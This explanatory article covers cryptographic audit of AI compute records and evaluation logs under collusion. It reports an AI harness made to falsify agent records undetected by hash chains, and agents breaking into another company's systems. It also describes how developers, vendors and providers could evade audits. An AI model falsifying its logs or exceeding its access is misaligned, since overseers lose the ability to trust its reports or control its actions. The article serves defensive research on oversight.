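# Verifiable audit of AI training-compute records and evaluation logs when the parties may collude

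## The records, the parties and what an audit has to prove

Verifiable audit of AI development means checking what an AI company reports against records that outsiders can test. The reports cover how much computation the company used to train a model, how the model did in safety tests and what happened when something went wrong. Outsiders mostly take these reports on trust, because the company holds the records behind them and those records often contain trade secrets or personal data. Work on the problem borrows from cryptography, financial auditing and arms control. Much of the difficulty is that the company may collude with the firm that stores its records, or with the auditor.

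Suppose a developer (the company that trains the model) announces that it used 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training and that the finished model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. An outsider wants to check both claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this task verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim, such as a training-compute figure, is true.

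The outsider first needs a claim precise enough to be proved false. A Claim of "10²⁵ operations" is ambiguous because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the chips may have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a run declared at 10²⁵, and the operator could honestly report either figure. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a rule from professional assurance work that a claim is auditable only if it specifies, before anyone gives a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching the verdict. Under this rule, the developer's first statement might become "The run that produced version 4.1, between February and April, used at most 10²⁵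 operations, including repeated operations, as shown by the data centre's job logs and the developer's saved training states." The second statement would have to name the test, the settings and the passing score.

### Three kinds of record

A compute record is any record of the computation used on a task, such as chip-hours, job logs, bills, power readings or saved training states. The data centre's scheduling software logs which job had which chips, the operator issues bills, a meter reads the power, and the developer's own code saves the half-trained model at intervals. Whoever administers one of these systems can alter or delete its records. Together, the records support a claim about how much computation was used, or that a run stayed under a threshold, but each supports less on its own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the inspector has a meter nobody can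 forge, but must separately assume that the declared computation ran, since a power reading cannot confirm that. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) wrote that developers had no technical means of proving to anyone else how they had trained a model, and that competition gave them reasons to under-report.

An evaluation log is the full record of a model test, with the model version, settings, prompts, outputs, tool calls and scores. The software that runs the test writes it, and whoever controls that software can change it. The log supports the claim that a stated model got a stated result on a stated test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what an outsider could check if a secure processor signed such a record, in the case of an agency that scores grant applications with a model:

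- the signature is valid and traces back to the hardware
- the processor loaded the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt
- nobody has changed the output since
- the file that the model scored is the file that the applicant submitted
- the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates any dispute

Whether the score was a sensible one is not on the list.

An incident report is a developer's or investigator's account of a harmful or unauthorised event involving an AI system, and it supports claims about what happened and why. Its writers choose what to include and rely on logs that others kept, so an error or gap in those logs passes into the report. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal,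 Cen and Ho, 2026). They worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from what they wrote.

### Who handles the records

A training run leaves its first traces on the chips. The compute provider, which operates the data centre, turns those traces into job logs and bills. The developer adds its training logs and saved states. A logging vendor may store all these records and vouch for their order and integrity. An evaluator tests the finished model and produces the evaluation log. An auditor from outside the developer checks the records and reports a verdict, though the public usually sees only a summary. An accusation goes to a judge, which here means anyone (a court, a regulator or an ordinary reader) who decides from the evidence alone whether the accusation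 holds.

One company often fills several of these roles. A cloud company that trains models on its own chips is both developer and compute provider, and probably its own logging vendor too. This overlap weakens safeguards such as Amazon's CloudTrail service, which protects the integrity of customers' activity logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the protection assumes Amazon is honest, an assumption that fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. When separate companies fill the roles, it can be hard to work out whom to blame. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring cloud providers to report violations. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an outside inspector would, so its silence could count as a sign of complicity.

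The records an auditor is allowed to see determine how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. In the table, a hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement about what it ran.

| Level | Records open to the auditor | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Written statements from the company; some non-public information about one system | Most of what the company states |
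| 2, moderate (months) | Samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records; information on past incidents | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving |
| 3, high (several years) | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic evidence of origin | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware attestations | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography |

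In January 2026 they judged that only level 1 was achievable immediately, and they expected auditors at the lower levels to have to trust claims about compute use. They say collusion among several parties can defeat even level 3. They called level 4, which is meant to withstand determined cheating, infeasible at the time.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every technical proposal in this field rests on three cryptographic tools.

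A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Under SHA-256, a widely used function, the word "hello" has a digest that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" has one that begins 185f8db3. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two files with the same digest. An auditor who keeps the 64-character digest of a large log can therefore check a year later that the log they are given is the same file. The digest alone does not show who wrote the file.

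A digital signature shows who signed a record. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an evaluator signs the line "version 4.1, test B, 12 of 100 dangerous tasks solved" and the developer changes the 12 to a 2, the check fails. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's signature standard notes that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence. This makes it transferable evidence, which a judge can check without trusting whoever presents it.

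Both assurances depend on who has the key. *AUDITA* (2026) attributes every signed message to the key's holder and does not aim to defend against insiders who sign with a valid key. Parties can also form a coalition, meaning that they share secrets and act together against the audit. For example, an evaluator could give its key to the developer, who could then write results and sign them as the evaluator.

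A commitment fixes a record without revealing it. The developer could publish the digest of its test score, but a score out of 100 has only 101 possible values, and a curious reader could hash them all and look for the match. So the developer draws a long random number r, joins it to the score m, and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Readers learn nothing useful from c. Later the developer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. To pass off a different score it would need a second pair with the same digest, which it cannot feasibly find.

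Commitments matter most when an auditor checks only a sample. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training, the provider posts commitments to its evidence before learning which randomly drawn intervals the checkers will open, so it cannot prepare those intervals specially or replace them afterwards. Commitments also help with privacy. *Mandato* (2026) puts hash commitments to sensitive values in its log so that the operator can disclose one value later without keeping personal data in bulk.

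None of the three tools shows that a record was true when someone wrote it. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations can write down 10²⁵, hash the file, sign it and publish a commitment, and every check will pass. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tried this on the record of an AI coding agent. The program that drives the agent, called a harness, also writes the record. They gave one harness a hash chain, in which each entry carries the digest of the one before, and made it falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

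*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses the same problem for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model. These customers need a reason to believe hashes that the company computes. The paper proposes tying those hashes to the training inputs and labels, which the customer supplies and can hash independently. Checks on neighbouring steps of the computation then extend the trust from this data to later steps.

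### Changed, complete, true, safe

People who call a record "verified" may mean any of four things.

Hashes and signatures show whether anyone has changed the record, provided that someone outside holds a reference copy of the digest. Without that copy, whoever controls the storage could alter an entry and recompute the whole hash chain, a weakness that *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges in its own design. Merkle trees, which arrange hashes in a tree, make these outside checks efficient for large logs.

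International auditing standards distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from **completeness**, which means that every event was recorded. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. In one constructed case, the agent's log is signed and its chain verifies, but it lists three emails with attachments while the firm's mail gateway lists four from the same account.

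The agent's log is the same whether it sent only approved emails or also sent an unapproved one and left it out. No rule that reads only this log can correctly return "supported", because it would return the same verdict if the claim were false. Better signatures do not help, because the omitted email has no entry to sign. One proven exception is enough to refute such a claim, but supporting it requires an independent record that would have revealed any violation. The same reasoning applies to the 10²⁵ figure, where the omission would be a stretch of training that the developer never logged. Baker and colleagues therefore ask inspectors to rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and undeclared data centres.

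Establishing that the record is **true** depends on having a second writer. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. Such records can have gaps even without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost tool calls from its record on 19 of 28 runs when used as released, because it rejected certain replies from the model and stored neither the reply nor the rejection. One AI model set to spot altered records by reading them caught 49% and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones; another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of clean ones. A ledger kept outside the harness did better on a later set, exposing 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding runs of a few minutes, and the researchers controlled the point through which everything between harness and model passed. The result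 is therefore encouraging for evaluation logs but only suggestive for training runs that last months.

The other three do not establish that the system is **safe**. A developer may truthfully report passing a test that measures the wrong thing, and Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that reduce danger as a separate unsolved problem. Brundage and colleagues describe other ways a correct finding can mislead. An audit can establish that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model in internal use, which they call portfolio blindness. The developer may also give the model a new tool or relax a filter after the audit, so that the finding no longer describes what customers are using.

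### The two guarantees

An audit that can end in an accusation should provide two guarantees. The detection guarantee is that a defined kind of misconduct leads to a verdict against someone responsible. The no-false-accusation guarantee is that a party which followed the rules is never found guilty, or is found guilty only with a small, stated probability. An audit needs both because an auditor could meet the first alone by accusing everyone and the second alone by accusing no one. Cryptographers' formal definitions of accountability combine the two.

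The goals of protecting honest firms and catching guilty ones conflict whenever a record is missing. In another case from Zhao and colleagues, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the log that should have held the approval for an email. Treating the gap as proof of a violation would convict an honest firm whose disk had failed, but ignoring all gaps would make deleting the log the safest course for a guilty firm. Zhao and colleagues propose returning "undecidable" on the email and reporting the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. That protects the honest firm from a false charge about the email, but it deters deletion only if the penalty for losing records is comparable to the penalty for what they might have shown.

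Identifying who is responsible can also be difficult. Suppose the developer's signed record lists 900 chip-hours for a job and the compute provider's signed bill lists 1,200. A judge cannot tell from these two documents alone which one is wrong. If the two companies agree beforehand to write 900, the judge will see no discrepancy.

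## Proving misconduct without accusing an honest party

Cryptographers have studied the difference between detecting a problem and identifying who is responsible mainly in elections, auctions and contract signing, where people must rely on an authority they may not trust. In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a general definition of what a judge should be able to establish in such cases. They applied it to protocols for those three tasks, found that one was unusable in practice, and repaired it.

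### Verdicts as formulas

In this line of work, a judge is a procedure that reads the evidence and issues a verdict. In *AUC*, Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) write each verdict as a logical formula. dis(D) means that party D was dishonest, and a judge can join these expressions with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). Three possible verdicts follow, where D is the developer and V is the logging vendor.

| Who actually cheated | dis(D) | dis(D) ∨ dis(V) | dis(D) ∧ dis(V) |
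|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | true | true | false |
| Only the vendor | false | true | false |
| Both | true | true | true |
| Neither | false | false | false |

A judge is fair if it issues only true verdicts. This formalizes the no-false-accusation guarantee. Definitions that model real cryptography allow a negligible chance of error, because someone might guess a key.

The verdict "D or V cheated" is fair even when V is innocent, provided that D cheated. But it only narrows the search to a group, so a regulator that fined both companies because of it could be punishing an honest one. Graf and colleagues use the term individual accountability for the stronger kind of verdict, which names a particular party. When the job record shows 900 chip-hours and the bill shows 1,200, a fair judge can say at most that the developer or the compute provider broke the rules. Even that assumes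 that two honest firms could not have reached different figures, for instance by counting idle chips differently.

The counterpart of the detection guarantee is completeness, which means that a violation always leads to a verdict. The 2010 definition leaves the designer of the audit to list the violations and the verdicts they call for. Let α stand for "an entry that the developer submitted is missing from the vendor's log". The designer could demand either of these:

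α ⇒ dis(D) | dis(V)

α ⇒ dis(D) ∨ dis(V)

The upright bar requires the judge to name the developer or the vendor, while ∨ lets the judge say that one of them cheated without saying which. Neither rule covers a training run that the developer never submitted, because α does not include it.

*Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) objects that rules of this form handle joint misconduct badly. Suppose the developer and the vendor each break a requirement independently, and the evidence shows it. A judge who names only the developer satisfies dis(D) | dis(V), and the vendor escapes. Requiring dis(D) ∧ dis(V) instead would convict an honest party whenever only one of them had cheated. The designer can write a separate trigger for each party's offence, but then the definition just restates the judge's procedure, which is a serious defect in a definition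 meant to cover every protocol. An audit regime is a single protocol, so its drafters can accept that defect, but they do need to write the separate triggers.

Kuesters and colleagues prove that verifiability is a restricted, and therefore weaker, form of accountability. A record is verifiable in this sense if the judge can tell whether a violation occurred, even without knowing who caused it. A judge who can always name the culprits can also do this, but a judge who can detect a violation cannot always name the culprits, as with the chip-hour documents. Verifiability would let the public stop relying on the developer's figure, but a regulator would still not know whom to penalise.

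Whether misconduct can be proved also depends on what the judge can see. Graf and colleagues describe a public judge, who uses only public information so that anyone can repeat the work, and a local judge, a participant who can also use private knowledge. In an election, Alice can tell that her ballot is missing from the public list because she knows she cast it, but outsiders cannot tell whether she is lying. The framework also allows for a mandated judge, an outside auditor who receives evidence too sensitive to publish. Most AI audits would need one, because job logs and test questions are confidential, and the public would then have to trust the auditor's verdict.

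Accountability is a weaker guarantee than prevention, since it only identifies someone responsible after the violation, but it can work under weaker assumptions. Systems that prevent inconsistent records usually need most of their members to be honest. Graf and colleagues cite a modified version of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain for known members, that can hold members to account for such records without assuming that any particular set of them is honest. These weaker assumptions make accountability attractive for an audit in which several parties may collude.

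### Exposed and suspected

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) had already built software, *PeerReview*, that does much of this, and tested it on a network filesystem, an email system and a system for broadcasting data. Each computer in the network, called a node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. A node logs each message before sending it and attaches a signed digest of its log. The recipient also logs the message and returns an acknowledgment with a signed digest of its own log, so each side has proof that the other recorded the exchange.

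In PeerReview, several other nodes act as witnesses for each node. At intervals, a witness requests the node's latest log entries, feeds the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the node's software, and compares the outputs with those in the log. If they differ, the signed digest and the log entries together prove the fault, and any other node can repeat the check.

The software then marks the faulty node as exposed, which means that somebody has proof against it. A node that ignores a message or a request for its log is only suspected, because the network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering. Haeberlen and colleagues prove a version of both guarantees:

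- **Completeness:** every correct node eventually suspects a node that never acknowledges a correct node's message. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one faulty node involved.
- **Accuracy:** no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

When parties collude, detecting "at least one faulty node involved" may not mean detecting all of them. If a developer sends a forbidden request to a complicit compute provider and the provider hides it, outsiders see only the provider's later messages. They may catch the provider without ever identifying the developer.

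PeerReview requires each node to have a key tied to a fixed identity and to run software that always gives the same output for the same input. It also requires at least one honest party among each node and its witnesses. If up to 20 of 100 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 20 witnesses to guarantee this. If the designers assign witnesses at random and accept a 1% chance that some node gets only faulty ones, six per node are enough, since 0.2⁶ × 100 is about 0.6%. An AI audit would have far fewer parties, and it could not rely on this calculation because a developer that knows its witnesses can try to recruit them.

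Replay can also miss false inputs. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and replaying its software reproduces the same report. Replay would likewise miss a false reading from a power meter. It also checks conduct only against the written protocol. If a shared storage system lets users contribute no space, replay won't flag those who use it without contributing. Similarly, if an audit rule sets no minimum period for keeping logs, a party could delete them early without breaking the rule.

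Nodes eventually have to delete old log entries. A suspected node may then become trusted again, but an exposed node stays exposed because the proof against it does not depend on the deleted entries. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, but a dispute over a training run could easily arise later than that.

### Deviating and causing a violation

PeerReview counts any departure from the protocol as a fault, which suits computers that should all run known software. Companies depart from procedures all the time, often harmlessly. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, therefore blame only parties whose deviation causes a violation of a stated rule. A group S counts as a cause if it meets three conditions:

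- a violation occurred and everyone in S deviated
- the same violation would still have occurred if everyone outside S had followed the protocol
- no smaller group within S would have been enough

Suppose that decrypting a confidential set of test questions takes two keys, one held by the evaluator (E) and the other by the vendor (V). If both use their keys to leak the questions, the cause is the pair {E, V}, because neither could have done it alone. If each commits a separate violation without the other's help, there are two causes, {E} and {V}. Künnemann and colleagues also write two separate causes with an "or", as E ∨ V, meaning that each party did enough to cause a violation. This can be confusing because in the notation of Graf and colleagues, dis(E) ∨ dis(V) leaves open which of them did anything.

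People can disagree about what would have happened otherwise. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, a hospital's system lets a doctor obtain an unusual patient file either on his own signature or with approval from the chief of medicine. The two collude and use the approval route. A loose reading of the conditions blames only the doctor, because he could have got the file alone. But he didn't get it alone, and the definition lets a designer require the imagined case to follow the same steps as the real one. Whoever writes the rules for an AI audit would face the same choice when a developer falsified a record with the vendor's help but could have done so alone.

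The 2018 paper also turned the definition into conditions that existing software can check, and used them to repair Accountable Algorithms, a protocol for checking computations by public authorities. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) removed the need to fix the list of parties in advance. An audit of a data centre would need this flexibility, since customers come and go.

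A judge cannot always identify everyone who deviated, whether or not they caused harm, because a company can pass a secret to another through a channel that no judge sees, and the rest of its conduct may look normal. Identifying only the parties whose deviations caused harm was meant to avoid this problem, but Künnemann and colleagues (2021) show that it does so only in part.

The counterexample also applies to a training run. Suppose a compute provider privately tells a developer to go ahead, and the developer, which was waiting for that message, starts a forbidden run. Both parties caused the violation. Now suppose the developer starts the same run unprompted, so it alone caused the violation. If the judge cannot see private messages, the evidence is identical in both cases and so is the verdict, which must be wrong in one of them. Complete accountability is therefore impossible whenever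 dishonest parties can talk in private. The 2018 definition avoided this result by treating all dishonest parties as a single adversary, which amounts to assuming that none of them bases its behaviour on signals from the others.

The developer gains little from this, because it broke the rule in either case. A judge who adopts the simplest explanation of the evidence will convict only the developer. Künnemann and colleagues show that, under several definitions of "simplest", the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol. One definition also guarantees that the verdict includes at least one member of every colluding group, who then has a reason to give evidence against the others. The researchers warn that a judge who relies on such an assumption should be aware of it, because court damages can depend on how many parties were at fault.

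### Catching cheats some of the time

If checking every record is impractical, an auditor can accept a known chance of catching each cheat, which cryptographers call covert security, as long as each detection comes with solid proof. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) added publicly verifiable proof of cheating to covert-security protocols in which two parties compute a joint result from private inputs.

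In a typical protocol of this kind, one party prepares ten encrypted copies of the computation. The other party picks nine at random to inspect and uses the tenth for the real calculation. If the first party corrupts one copy, it escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened, so the chance of detection is 9 in 10. If it prepares only two copies and the other party inspects one, the chance is 1 in 2.

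A checker who catches a cheat also needs evidence that would convince a judge. A cheat who learns that the checker has picked the corrupted copy can break off the connection and blame the network, leaving the checker without proof. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with signed oblivious transfer, in which the checker receives signed material for the copies it has picked, but the other party never learns which ones those are. A cheat must therefore hand over signed evidence before knowing whether it is incriminating. The checker can turn that evidence into a certificate that anyone can verify, but cannot produce one against an honest party without forging a signature.

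A regulator can compensate for a modest detection rate with a larger penalty. Suppose that cheating brings a developer a gain G if it escapes and costs it F if a judge convicts it. If ε is the chance of detection, cheating pays only when

(1 − ε)G > εF.

If cheating is caught with probability ε = 1/2, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating to deter it. At ε = 1/10, it must be at least nine times as large. No fine compensates an honest developer for a false conviction, so forging a certificate of misconduct must be practically impossible, even in a scheme that misses half of all cheating.

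Spot checks of training records have the same weakness. A developer that has committed to its records can still refuse to open the interval that the auditor picks. Oblivious transfer would remedy this, but the developer would have to send every interval in encrypted form, and saved training states are very large. A rule that makes refusal itself an offence looks more realistic.

### A contradiction and a missing message

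An evaluator might sign two conflicting statements about the same run of test B on version 4.1. The statement it gives the regulator lists 12 of 100 dangerous tasks as solved, and the one it gives the developer lists 2. To convict the evaluator, a judge needs the evaluator's public key, both statements and a rule against signing two results for one run. The signatures are transferable evidence, so anyone can supply the statements.

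The rule should let an honest evaluator that finds a mistake sign a correction naming the earlier result. Otherwise, its two conflicting results may be taken as proof of misconduct. The rule should also hold a key's owner responsible for anything signed with the key until the owner reports it stolen, because any cheat could otherwise claim that someone else had signed.

The contradiction can't be used until the same reader has both statements. In the PeerReview paper's toy example, each server has 10 units of storage to lend. A server that grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another has broken the rules, but each client sees a normal grant, and they discover the problem by comparing messages. PeerReview therefore makes nodes forward the signed digests they receive to the signer's witnesses. Log keepers that show different histories to different readers create the same problem on a larger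 scale.

A disputed delivery is harder to settle. Suppose the developer says that it submitted the log entry for a training run on Tuesday, and the vendor says that nothing arrived. The developer can show a signed copy of the entry, but it could have signed that copy this morning. The vendor can show a log without the entry, but its log would look the same if it had thrown the entry away. At least three histories fit the evidence:

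- the developer never sent the entry
- the vendor received the entry and discarded it
- the network lost the entry

If an entry is missing, the vendor may have discarded it, the developer may be lying about having sent it, or the network may have failed to deliver it. The judge cannot tell which happened, so it cannot safely accuse either party or even conclude that one of them cheated. As a result, a vendor that did discard the entry goes unpunished.

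A reliable network would justify only the group verdict. Künnemann and colleagues show this with an example they call Whodunit, in which S sends a value to A and both report it to a trusted third party. If the reports differ, S may have misreported what it sent or A may have misreported what it received. The third party sees the same two reports either way, so it can't tell which happened. An auditor comparing the two chip-hour documents has the same problem.

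Basin, Radomirović and Schmid studied this problem in elections in *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020). A voter claims that the authority mishandled her ballot, and the authority claims that it followed the procedure. They call a dispute resolvable only if any third party can determine who is right, even though either side may be lying and some voters never vote. They also require the voter to have the necessary evidence by the end of the election, and work out which kinds of communication channel make that possible.

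One remedy is a receipt in which the vendor signs a digest of the entry and a promise to include it in the log. The developer keeps the receipt. If the vendor later signs a log without the entry, the receipt and the log contradict each other, and the judge can convict the vendor as in the evaluator's case.

A dishonest vendor can take an entry and refuse to sign a receipt, which leaves the developer unable to prove that it submitted the entry. A rule that assigns this risk to one party lets the other frame it. If the developer must hold a receipt for every entry, the vendor can make it look guilty by refusing one. If the vendor is liable for entries without receipts, the developer can claim submissions it never made.

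A channel that other people can observe helps when two parties dispute whether a message was delivered. In PeerReview, a sender that gets no acknowledgment passes the message to the recipient's witnesses, who forward it. An honest recipient that never got the original can accept the message now. A dishonest one must also accept it or remain suspected. The witnesses never learn whether the original was sent or received, but this no longer matters if the submission deadline has not passed.

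In *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (Ford, 2019), the sender collects acknowledgments from a minimum number of witnesses, whichever ones answer. With seven witnesses, at most two of them dishonest, the minimum can be five. The dishonest two cannot block a submission by staying silent, and any five acknowledgments include at least three honest ones. Witnesses also decline to acknowledge messages for rounds they have already left, which makes backdating difficult. If the vendor must log everything that five witnesses have acknowledged, it can no longer protect itself by refusing to sign. None of this helps when the developer and the vendor agree to leave an entry out.

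### What each kind of evidence can prove

The kinds of evidence in these cases differ in how many innocent explanations they leave open. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | Strongest verdict it can support | What could mislead the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory signatures | Two signed results for one test run | The signer cheated | A stolen key; a correction not marked as one |
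| Failed deterministic check | Replaying signed inputs gives a different output from the signed one | The party that signed the output cheated | The wrong reference software; a computation that does not repeat exactly |
| Statistical mismatch | Scores or power readings far outside the expected range | The declared record is probably false, with a stated error rate | Chance; a poor model of what is normal |
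| Missing record | No log entry after the deadline | The responsible party is suspected, or has broken a duty to keep records | A lost message; a failed disk |
| Testimony | An employee describes an unlogged run | None by itself; grounds for an investigation | A lie or a mistake |

A failed deterministic check is slightly weaker evidence than contradictory signatures because the judge also needs the right software and must know who vouched for the inputs. If the developer signed the output but the compute provider supplied the inputs, a mismatch may support only a verdict against the two as a group. Large training runs often do not repeat bit for bit, and a check that has to tolerate small differences is statistical rather than deterministic.

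Statistical evidence can mislead when cheating is rare. Dai and colleagues measured a 49% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate for one AI model. At those rates, a detector checking 1,000 records, 50 of them altered, would flag about 25 altered records and 48 clean ones, so about two in three accusations would be false. Requiring several independent alarms before accusing anyone would reduce false accusations, but rerunning the same detector on the same record does not make its errors independent. The detector's flags are better used to choose which records to replay.

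A missing record ranks below an odd statistic as evidence, even though it can look more damning, because nobody can reliably estimate how often honest firms lose logs. It ranks higher if, for example, five witnesses acknowledged an entry and the vendor then signed a log without it, since the judge then has something close to contradictory signatures. If the rules require the vendor to preserve entries, the judge can also treat the loss as a separate offence, as Zhao and colleagues propose.

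Testimony comes last because a judge has to trust the person who gives it. Yet it is often the only evidence of a private conversation, such as the one in which the compute provider told the developer to go ahead. An employee who describes that conversation can tell an auditor which messages, keys or machines to examine, though the description does not prove that the provider took part.

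## Logs that reveal later changes and conflicting copies

Contradictory signatures are the strongest evidence a judge can have, but a logging vendor that signs each entry separately may never produce any, because it can drop an entry without contradicting anything it has signed. The usual remedy is to make the vendor sign a short value that depends on the whole log so far. Any later change to those entries then conflicts with a signature that someone else already holds.

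### Chains and trees

The simplest value of this kind is the end of a hash chain. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the entries, for instance a data centre's daily job records, the vendor computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

for each new entry and signs the latest result. Altering e₃ changes c₃ and every value after it. So does deleting e₃ or swapping it with e₄.

To check one old record in a chain, an auditor must recompute every link that follows it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a tree. For a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a chain might require 800 MB of evidence, while their prototype supplied 3 KB.

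The design starts from a Merkle tree. For a log with eight entries, the vendor hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, is left.

```
                    root
              /              \
          h14                  h58
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
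   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
   |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
   e1   e2   e3   e4    e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Here h6 is the hash of entry 6, h56 covers entries 5 and 6, and h58 covers entries 5 to 8. Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to check that a particular job record really is entry 6. The vendor supplies three hashes, h5, h78 and h14, and the auditor works upwards:

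1. h6 = H(e6)
2. h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
3. h58 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
4. root = H(h14 ‖ h58)

If the last value matches the root, the record was in the log at that position. The three hashes make up an inclusion proof. An altered record would produce a different root.

The proof takes one hash for each level of the tree, so it needs three for eight entries and at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ for n entries. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and doubling the log adds one more. The auditor sees none of the other entries, but could work out an easily guessed entry from h5. The vendor should therefore attach a random number to each entry before hashing it, as with the committed test score.

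The vendor signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. Anyone with this signed root can hold the vendor to every entry beneath it.

As the log grows, the auditor also needs to check that each new version keeps the old entries unchanged. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, H(h14 ‖ h56). With eight entries, the root is H(h14 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)). The vendor sends h14, h56 and h78, which together form a consistency proof. The auditor combines the first two to get the old root, then all three to get the new one. Both roots are computed from the same h14 and h56, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. The auditor can check this without reading any entries.

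The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. A company that issues a false certificate lets someone impersonate a site, and the logs let the site's owner find out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes its tree as essentially the one Crosby and Wallach proposed. A consistency proof takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where n is the number of entries in the larger log. The specification also adds a 0 byte to the front of each entry, and a 1 byte to the front of each pair of hashes, before hashing them. Without these bytes, a dishonest vendor could pass off the joined string h5 ‖ h6 as an entry.

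### What a published root catches

Once an outsider holds a signed root, the vendor cannot edit, delete, insert or reorder entries under that root without failing a later check. In Crosby and Wallach's design, this holds even if the developer that submitted an entry later colludes with the vendor, as long as the developer followed the procedure at submission and immediately passed the vendor's signed root to an auditor. If the two companies rewrite the entry a month later, the auditor can detect the change by checking the log against its copy of the root.

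The design assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible. It also needs some auditor to check every root, because a vendor that knows nobody will examine a root can tamper with the newest entries under it.

An honest vendor sometimes has to delete an entry, for example because an evaluation log contains personal data, and needs a way to do so without raising suspicion. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, addressed this problem in a log of software updates for Debian, a version of Linux. When the Debian archive must withdraw a package for legal reasons, it adds a signed notice to the log with the time and the reason, and anyone who asks for the package gets the notice instead. Crosby and Wallach went further by letting the vendor prove that it deleted only entries that the agreed rules allow it to delete.

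A signed root, like any hash or signature, does not show that the entries are true or that the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a party submits its own entries, even an independently held copy of the root cannot reveal an omission. *Agent Flight Recorder* accordingly excludes completeness from its design goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor with the log and its published roots can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can only be true of decisions that were recorded in the log.

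Numbering log entries can reveal that some are missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in systems of several AI agents, places a recorder at each point an agent must pass through to act, such as a call to a model or a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so a log that runs 41, 42, 44 is missing entry 43. A data centre's scheduler could number its jobs in the same way. But a job that someone starts without the scheduler gets no number and leaves no gap, and *HANSARD* has the same limitation for channels without a recorder.

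Certificate Transparency handles omissions and false entries better than a log of training runs does. Browsers can refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which gives issuers a strong reason to submit them all, and website owners can spot false entries because they know which certificates they ordered. A trained model works just as well if nobody logged the run that produced it, and no outsider has a list of the runs a developer should have logged.

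For evaluation logs, a regulator could create a similar incentive by refusing any test result that lacks an inclusion proof, and evaluators could check the logs for results falsely attributed to them. For compute records, the nearest equivalent would be a compute provider that refuses to start a job until the developer has logged it. That would fail if the provider colluded with the developer to leave a job out of the log.

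### How often to publish

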